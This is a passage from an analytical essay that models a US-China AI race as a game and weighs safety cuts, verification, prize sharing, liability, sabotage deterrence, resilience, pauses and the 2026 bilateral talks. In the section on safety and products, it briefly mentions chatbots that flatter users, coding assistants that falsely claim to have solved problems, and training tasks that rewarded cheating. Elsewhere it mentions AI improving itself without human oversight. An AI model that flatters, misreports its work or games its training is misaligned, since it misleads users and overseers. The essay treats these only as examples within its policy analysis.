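The argument is therefore a reason to save most of the caution for when AI is close to AGI. A single value of c cannot represent this, because c would have to be small for early acceleration and large for late acceleration. A country that races now, hoping to slow down later, could also find slowing down hardest at the end, when its rival might be about to finish.

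Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also note that much safety research tries to find out whether a model is dangerous. The answer is of little use to a developer that would lose too much by stopping. OpenAI could act on its worries about Astra because it was willing to lose two weeks. Better AI may not do much to speed up other precautions, such as passing laws or negotiating with a rival government.

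### When safety improves the product

Some safety work also makes AI more useful. Customers don't want a chatbot that flatters them into bad decisions, or a coding assistant that falsely claims to have solved a problem. When Anthropic checked its training environments in April, it fixed broken tasks as well as tasks that rewarded cheating. These fixes probably made its models more useful.

A racing country would have no reason to cut safety work that saves at least as much time as it takes. Sparing that work means the country's cuts would gain it less speed but also add less danger. Suppose that half of all safety work is of this kind, so a racing country cuts only the other half. In the worked example, racing might then add 15 percentage points to its chance of arriving first instead of 30, and g would fall from 24 to 12. If c also fell by half, from 10 to 5, the race would still be a prisoner's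 dilemma.

Developers in a race are most likely to neglect safety work that customers never notice, such as monitoring internal systems or testing for rare disasters. Pleasant and reliable products are therefore weak evidence that a developer would keep doing this work in a race.

### Could reaching AGI sooner be safer?

The political scientist Sarah Kreps argues that delay also has dangers. In her chapter of the 2025 collection, she describes a "pre-AGI zone", when governments know that powerful AI is coming but cannot tell how close their rivals are or what they intend. She thinks governments are more likely to miscalculate because of this uncertainty than because of AI's power. The United States and the Soviet Union went through crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba between 1945 and 1962, when they were deeply uncertain about each other.

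Faster development would shorten this period. Kreps also thinks AGI could help prevent wars by forecasting their causes. For example, it might show a government how a rival would interpret a blockade or how economic sanctions could backfire. If rival governments used similar forecasts, they would be less likely to misread each other.

In the RAND model, a shorter period of uncertainty would reduce c. Suppose each year of waiting for AGI carries a 1 percent chance of a war in which each country would lose 200. Each country's expected loss is then about 2 per year, so racing would avoid a loss of about 20 if it brought AGI ten years sooner. If the race itself added 10 in danger, c would be 10 − 20 = −10. Each country would get 70 if both raced and 60 if both were careful, so the game would be a deadlock and neither would want an agreement to slow down.

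Because c measures the difference between hasty and careful development, it could be negative even if hasty AGI were very dangerous, provided that the longer wait for careful development were more dangerous. Abraham and colleagues are therefore too quick to call a negative c implausible on the grounds that it would mean uncontrolled AGI benefited both countries.

But Kreps's argument depends on AGI being far enough away that racing could bring it much closer. She assumes that full AGI is 15 to 30 years away. In the same collection, Brundage predicted that by the end of 2027, computers would do almost every economically valuable computer task better and more cheaply than people. If AGI were that close, racing might save two years at most. In the example, c would be 10 − 4 = 6, and the race would still be a prisoner's dilemma.

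Kreps also assumes that governments can follow each other's progress through signs such as published test results and the size of data centres, but a race gives them reasons to hide these. She recognises this problem and describes openness as a prisoner's dilemma, because a country that reveals its progress may lose out to one that doesn't. A secretive race could therefore be shorter but more confusing. Brundage expects speed itself to cause crises. A government might attack if it believed a rival was weeks away from disabling its nuclear weapons, or automated forces might start fighting before anyone could stop them.

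Kreps also does not recommend cutting safety work. She wants development to be quick but thoughtful, which a country might achieve with more chips or more researchers. Her case for speed supports the accelerated strategy in the RAND model only if going faster requires a country to give up safety.

### Why expert estimates of catastrophe are not estimates of c

Many experts have estimated the chance that AI will cause a catastrophe, and their estimates depend partly on what they count as a catastrophe. Roussel and colleagues report that the median forecast for human extinction is often around 5 percent, while an older survey's estimate for a bad or extremely bad outcome was 31 percent. Other estimates cover a single existing model. In March 2026, the AI evaluation organisation METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from misaligned actions by Claude Opus 4.6 was "very low but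 not negligible" (METR, 2026).

The term c includes only the danger that acceleration adds, so none of these figures is an estimate of it. To estimate c, an expert would have to give the probability of a catastrophe in a race, the probability under careful development, and a value for the harm a catastrophe would do. Multiplying the difference between the two probabilities by that value would give c.

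A single forecast usually combines the risk with a race and the risk without one. Suppose an expert thinks a race and careful development are equally likely, and puts the overall chance of catastrophe at 5 percent. The expert might believe the risk is 8 percent with a race and 2 percent without one. If each country would lose 200 in a catastrophe, c is 200 times the difference of 6 percentage points, or 12. But risks of 5.5 and 4.5 percent also average 5 percent, and they make c only 2.

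A forecast can also be low when c is large. An expert who is confident that governments will be careful might put the risk at 5 percent, but think it would be 20 percent in a race. With the same loss from a catastrophe, c would be 30.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) argues that the risk of disaster from building AI depends on how carefully developers train and test their models, and on whether they hold them back when something looks wrong. If he is right, c could be large, but he does not give a number for it.

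Roussel and colleagues do give a figure, the 15 percent chance that a racing winner loses control, but they base it on expert forecasts of the total risk and attribute all of that risk to haste. In the worked example, 15 percentage points of added risk would make c equal to 30 and mutual restraint stable. If careful development already carried a 5 percent risk, haste would add only 10 points. Then c would be 20, less than the 24 that a country gains by accelerating, and the race would again be a prisoner's dilemma.

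## What could move both countries to restraint?

In the worked example, a country gains 24 by accelerating and adds only 10 to the shared danger, so it races even against a careful rival. A proposal for restraint has to close that gap of 14 or give each country time to respond to the other before AGI arrives. Several proposals could do this in theory, but most work only if each country can check what the other is doing.

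### Verification

Verification can help each country trust the other and respond to cheating sooner. But it doesn't change the prizes, the odds or the danger, so in the one-shot game with c = 10 it does not move either country to restraint.

At c = 30, each country needs to be 80 percent sure that the other will hold back, and inspections could provide that confidence. *Who's Driving?* (Young, 2025) models AI developers who face random audits, each with an 80 percent chance of catching a cheat. If a country initially thought its rival was as likely to cheat as not, one clean audit would raise its confidence to 83 percent, just enough for it to hold back. If it started with 40 percent confidence, one clean audit would raise that to only 77 percent, so it would need a second, which would raise it to 94 percent.

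Audits could be quite rare in the repeated game. With c at 10 and a 10 percent chance of AGI in each round, restraint lasts if a country has at least a 16 percent chance per round of noticing that its rival is racing. Young assumes, without measuring it, that an audit catches a cheating country 80 percent of the time. At that rate, audits held at random in one round out of five would just meet the standard. His proof that cooperation can last relies on a theorem for games in which everyone sees every move, although his audits would miss one cheat in five.

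After discovering a secret programme, a country still needs time to match it. Suppose discovery takes 18 months and matching takes another 12. If AGI has a 20 percent chance of arriving each year, that total of 2.5 years is slightly too long to deter cheating, since the limit is 2.4 years. Inspections that cut discovery to three months would solve the problem. If the chance of AGI were 50 percent a year, the limit would be nine months, and a country that needed 12 months to build data centres would be too slow even if inspections revealed the programme immediately.

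Governments also need time to decide. Amodei, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, compares political institutions to Treebeard, who takes a whole day to say hello in *The Lord of the Rings*. A government could save time by deciding on its response in advance, as Young proposes for a consortium of developers. A member would lose access to shared models within 72 hours of its confirmed violation, without a political debate.

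### What inspectors could and could not see

Chips are probably the easiest part of an AI programme to check. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, compare their importance to that of uranium in the nuclear age. They suggest monitoring shipments, keeping inventories and updating the chips' built-in software so that each chip reports its location. They treat the software update as a well-defined technical problem. Confirming that a country has scrapped its old chips is harder, and they class it with problems that have no purely technical solution.

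Nuclear inspections work partly because inspectors can measure a physical material. Young points out that they can check how far a country has enriched its uranium without seeing classified designs. Counting a country's chips would reveal similarly little about how it builds its AI.

A large data centre is hard to hide, but its location doesn't show who is using it. Chinese companies, for example, can rent computing power in other countries. The US Commerce Department moved to restrict this in November 2026, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). A treaty that counted only the chips on each country's soil would miss those its companies rent abroad.

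Training runs are even harder to verify. Young proposes, but does not test, a system in which developers would register the design and computing power of each major run beforehand, in a cryptographic record that nobody could alter later. A developer could then prove that it had kept to the plan by using a *zero-knowledge proof*, which shows that a statement is true without revealing anything else. This might expose a developer that exceeded its registered limits, but to find unregistered runs, inspectors would also have to know what all the other chips were doing.

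None of these checks would show whether a country was moving resources away from safety, because the same chips in the same building can train a model one week and test it for dangers the next. Inspectors would need to see computing logs and staff assignments, and judge whether the safety work was any good.

Biological arms control is a closer precedent for AI than nuclear arms control, because much of the equipment for making vaccines can also make weapons. The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspection body and relies on information its members volunteer. The Soviet Union ran a large, secret biological weapons programme after joining it.

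The two countries could instead agree to limit their chips or the size of their training runs, which would be easier to check. But such a limit would not stop either country from neglecting safety. It might even tempt a country to take chips away from safety work, since that country could no longer speed up by buying more.

### Sharing the prize

A country would have less reason to race if the winner had to share. Under a *windfall clause*, whoever makes extraordinary gains from AI hands over part of them. In the RAND model, each unit that the winner gives the loser narrows the gap between the prizes by two and, with x at 0.2, lowers g by 0.6. The table shows the effect with c at 10:

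| Winner gives loser | First and second prize | g | Trust needed to hold back |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 and 20 | 24 | No amount is enough |
| 10 | 90 and 30 | 18 | No amount is enough |
| 25 | 75 and 45 | 9 | 90 percent |
| 30 | 70 and 50 | 6 | 60 percent |
| 40 | 60 and 60 | 0 | None |

The race stops being a prisoner's dilemma when the winner gives up a little over 23, or nearly a quarter of the first prize. Two evenly matched countries would lose nothing by agreeing to this in advance, because each would still expect 60 from mutual restraint.

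Tan works out how much sharing it would take to close the suicide region, where countries deploy AGI at an expected loss because they fear that their rival will do so first. The follower's share must be at least:

S* = (1 − π)D / (I + 2(1 − π)D)

If the investment is 10, the chance of a safe AGI is 80 percent and a catastrophe causes each country a loss of 100, the follower needs 40 percent. If the loss is 500, the follower needs 48 percent.

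A worse catastrophe calls for more sharing in Tan's model but less in the RAND model, where the necessary transfer would fall from 23 to 7 if c rose from 10 to 20. The models differ because Tan's countries expect their rival to deploy, so the danger doesn't deter them and restraint depends entirely on sharing.

A bigger difficulty is that the winner might not share. If AGI brought the kind of dominance that supporters of racing expect, nobody could force the winner to keep its promise. Even if the two countries agreed to split everything equally, with c at 10 the race would still be a prisoner's dilemma unless they thought the winner was at least 58 percent likely to do so. A promise to share is therefore least reliable when the gap between the prizes is largest, which is also when sharing would help most.

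One way around this is to share the technology during development. Members of Young's consortium would regularly pool their models, so that each received something before anyone had won. But a country could take the pooled models and race ahead with them.

A country that expects to win also has less reason to agree to restraint. In the earlier example, the United States would win 80 percent of the time if both countries made the same choice. Its expected payoff is 74 if both race. If both held back and the winner gave up 25, that would fall to 69, while China's would rise from 26 to 51. China could compensate the United States, perhaps with trade concessions, and still be better off, but the two governments would first have to agree on the odds.

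American policy is currently making second place worth less by tightening chip controls. Tan, however, would combine sharing with verification. If a country were guaranteed a share, it would have less reason to rush out an unsafe AGI when it saw it was about to lose.

### Making the reckless builder pay

Liability penalizes only the country that cuts corners. In the worked example, a penalty above 14 for accelerating would remove a country's incentive to race against a careful rival, and a penalty above 24 would also remove its incentive to race against a rival that is racing. Restraint would then be the dominant strategy, and neither country would need to trust the other. If inspectors caught cheating only 80 percent of the time, the penalty would have to be above 30 for the same effect.

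Tan applies the penalty to a country that deploys an unsafe AGI. He concludes that the penalty should be at least twice the harm D that a catastrophe would do to each country, because both countries suffer it. With the same numbers as before, the penalty is 200. A country would then deploy first only if AGI were worth at least 62.5 to it, up from 12.5 without liability. At 62.5, the expected benefit to the two countries together equals the investment plus the expected harm to both.

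Courts could not collect such a penalty if the catastrophe destroyed them. Tan accepts this and would make the builder put up the money before deployment, in an escrow account or through a catastrophe bond. The builder would lose the money if it deployed without an independent safety certificate, whether or not disaster followed.

Tan's equations do not match this design. In them, the builder pays the penalty only if the AGI turns out to be unsafe, which happens 20 percent of the time in the example. If the builder were certain to lose its collateral by deploying without a certificate, a penalty of 40 would deter it as much as Tan's 200. In general, a penalty that is certain needs to be only 2(1 − π)D. Tan considers collateral of 2D impossible in practice when D is global ruin, so this correction makes his idea more practical when the chance of catastrophe is low.

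It is still hard to see who would hold the collateral. A government can demand it from its own companies, but that restrains only one side of an international race. In a deal between the United States and China, a neutral custodian would have to hold assets worth about a quarter of the first prize and be able to keep them from a superpower that wanted them back. Tan also admits that a country might consider total dominance worth losing its collateral.

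### The threat of sabotage

Hendrycks and colleagues think fear of sabotage, rather than trust in each other's promises, could restrain states. They argue that a state will see a rival's bid for superintelligence as a threat to its survival, whether or not the rival can control the result, and may therefore sabotage it. The sabotage could range from secretly spoiling a training run to bombing a data centre. If every state expected this, none would dare to bid for superintelligence. Hendrycks and colleagues call this *Mutual Assured AI Malfunction*, or MAIM, after the mutual assured destruction of the nuclear age, and believe that it already describes the position of the leading AI powers.

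Sabotage gives each country in the RAND model a third choice. Suppose a country that raced alone had a 50 percent chance of being sabotaged, and that successful sabotage would return both countries to the payoff of 60 they get from mutual restraint. The racing country would also lose whatever the attack destroyed. If that loss were greater than 14, the country would do better not to race. The threat of sabotage can therefore deter a country from racing even if sabotage often fails, provided that the country believes the threat.

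The threat of sabotage is harder to believe, because a careful country that discovers its rival racing can race too instead of carrying out the threat. With c at 10, racing would get it 50. Sabotage that was certain to succeed would get it 60, but if a war would lower its payoff by 200, a 5 percent risk of starting one would cancel the gain of 10. The threat is more believable when the danger is greater or when it is too late to catch up. A country that could no longer improve its odds by racing would be left with 26, so it would gain 34 from successful sabotage, enough to justify up to a 17 percent risk of war.

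The RAND political scientist Michael Mazarr doubts that either country could carry out the threat. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, he argues that neither could hit the hundreds of relevant targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. There is also no obvious moment to attack, since superintelligence is likely to come in many small steps and intelligence about a rival's progress is unreliable. He fears that each side would watch the other with near paranoia and might start a war by mistake.

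Hendrycks and colleagues recognise some of these dangers and recommend that states make clear in advance how they would escalate, build data centres far from cities, and give each other some visibility into those centres. The last recommendation means that deterrence by sabotage needs some of the same verification as an agreement to hold back.

Deterrence also requires each country to leave a careful rival alone. Suppose sabotaging a careful rival would raise a country's chance of arriving first from 50 to 70 percent. If arriving first is worth 80 more than arriving second, the country gains 16 on average from sabotage, so it would attack unless it expected to lose more than 16 from retaliation. Both countries might then sabotage each other even if neither was racing.

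Philip Root reaches a similar result. He begins with a one-shot game in which mutual cooperation would produce the most economic growth, but mutual sabotage is the dominant outcome. He then adds "wonder weapons" (destabilising weapons that come with an AGI breakthrough), followed by repeated play and preemptive strikes, and each addition makes the competition worse.

Repetition makes restraint easier in the RAND model, but a longer contest also gives each side more opportunities to attack, which may explain Root's finding. A country whose data centres have been destroyed may not be able to catch up by racing, which increases the advantage of striking first.

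Root's last version of the game is more hopeful. He adds dangers that build up over time, such as misuse, misalignment and the spread of AI to more actors, and finds that these could create conditions for cooperation on nonproliferation, much as a larger c does in the RAND model.

### Resilience instead of threats

Mazarr would replace the threat of sabotage with a "Resilient Equilibrium". The United States and China would formally promise not to attack each other's AI programmes, and the United States would improve its intelligence on AI abroad and keep investing to avoid falling far behind. Above all, it would make itself harder to hurt by protecting infrastructure, dispersing data centres and preparing the public for disruption. He argues that nuclear peace came from each side's ability to retaliate after an attack, and that MAIM reverses this logic by making the first strike routine.

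In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) want the United States to become more resilient and to develop ways of countering its adversaries' AI-enabled weapons. The restraint they have in mind is mostly restraint from attacking. They explicitly say that their strategy is not meant to win the race or to slow it.

Resilience could make racing more attractive, because it reduces the harm from a catastrophe. Suppose better defences cut c from 30 to 15. Two countries that would have raced anyway now get 45 each instead of 30. But two countries that trusted each other enough to hold back when c was 30 now have a reason to race, because c has fallen below g, which is still 24. When both race, each gets 45 instead of the 60 it got by holding back.

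A country's resilience might also reduce what it loses by coming second, if its defences made it harder to dominate. If B rose from 20 to 60 while c fell to 15, g would fall to 12, and the countries would need the same 80 percent trust as before. Defences against a rival's AI are therefore a safer way to encourage restraint than defences that only limit damage from accidents.

Mazarr's plan depends on his view that superintelligence will arrive gradually and unevenly, so there will be no single moment when one country could dominate. Some developers expect faster change. In June 2026 Anthropic warned that AI might soon be able to improve itself without human oversight, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic calls for global pause in AI development before humans lose control* (2026). If that happened, a country could fall behind before its new defences were ready.

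### Would a pause count as restraint?

Anthropic responded to its own warning by calling for a globally coordinated pause or slowdown. In July, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies, including senior executives, signed a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the US government to help build the tools to slow AI development if that ever became necessary (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*).

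The frontier lab employees who signed the open letter did not ask anyone to slow down yet. They wrote, in the text thezvi quotes in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, that companies and countries are "under intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" and that the world still lacks the technical and governance tools to control the pace of development across the whole frontier. The signers were in a good position to know what their companies could monitor, so their statement is fairly strong evidence that verification is not ready.

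Sam Altman also said that summer that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development" so that society could prepare, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). In November Dario Amodei went further and outlined a law for frontier AI companies in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. The law would require companies to assess their risks and admit outside evaluators, and it would let the government block dangerous training. A company would also wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause.

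Axios reported in December that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", which usually means that an industry has bent regulation to its own advantage. Large companies can afford rules that would burden a smaller competitor. But a rule that suits Anthropic could still reduce the danger, so Sacks's objection does not settle whether the wait is a good idea.

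The law would solve part of the problem between American companies, because none of them would lose ground to another by waiting. But it would not bind Chinese companies. China is about six to nine months behind, so two or three 90-day waits would use up the American lead, unless China's progress depended on copying American models.

In the RAND model, a country that shows restraint accepts worse odds if its rival races. A single 90-day wait may not change the odds of a country with a long lead, so even one that planned to race later might wait. A rule requiring a wait before every new generation of AI models would be much closer to restraint in RAND's sense.

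The difference also affects how much the other side can learn from a pause. Suppose Beijing thinks Washington is equally likely to want mutual restraint or to plan to race at the end, and is sure that Washington would pause if it wanted restraint. If Washington would also agree 80 percent of the time to a pause that sacrifices little while planning to race, seeing one should raise Beijing's estimate that Washington wants restraint only from 50 to 56 percent. If a Washington planning to race would agree just 10 percent of the time to a pause that sacrifices a lot, seeing one should raise that estimate to 91 percent, enough for restraint at c = 30.

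At c = 10, China would not hold back in a one-shot game even if it trusted the United States completely. An American pause could still make sense if most of the danger came from whoever won, because a careful leader would then be protecting itself. The United States would be using its lead for safety, but the pause would not get China to do the same.

### Where the US-China talks stand

The two governments agreed at a summit in Beijing in May 2026 to hold new talks on AI safety. Chow (2026) reported in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* that former American officials told the South China Morning Post the talks would give Washington valuable insight into China's progress and weaknesses. The chance to learn this gives Washington a reason to attend, though it may also make Beijing more guarded.

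China and the United States held their first dialogue on AI in September as part of trade negotiations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication* (2026). Later that month, the two presidents agreed to continue the dialogue and to set up a channel for warning each other about AI incidents. China's official account, in Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026), matches the White House's on both points.

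Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, said in November that he also expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). Better tests could make careful development faster, so a country would gain less speed by cutting safety work. With c at 10, the race would stop being a prisoner's dilemma if cutting safety added less than 12.5 percentage points to a country's chance of arriving first, instead of 30. Sharing test methods alone is unlikely to reduce the advantage that much.

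The warning channel could be more useful if the countries ever agreed to hold back. If it let them clear up four out of five false alarms in the earlier example, the chance of a grim trigger starting a race by mistake would fall from 31 percent to 8 percent. But Berkowitz noted in September that it was unclear which incidents would justify using the channel. By mid-November neither government had said publicly who would staff it or what would happen after a warning, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

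When the presidents met in Shenzhen on 19 November, Xi called for closer coordination on AI's security risks, and Trump listed "super intelligence" among areas for more cooperation (Xiong's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026)). The same day, Trump opposed global rules that might constrain AI (EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026)). Bessent said afterwards that the best defence against dangerous Chinese models was for American companies to keep their lead, according to AsiaOne.

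None of the steps announced so far limits how fast either country may develop AI, so there is no agreement yet for inspectors to check. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami, where they still have to settle tariff cuts and the future of their trade truce.
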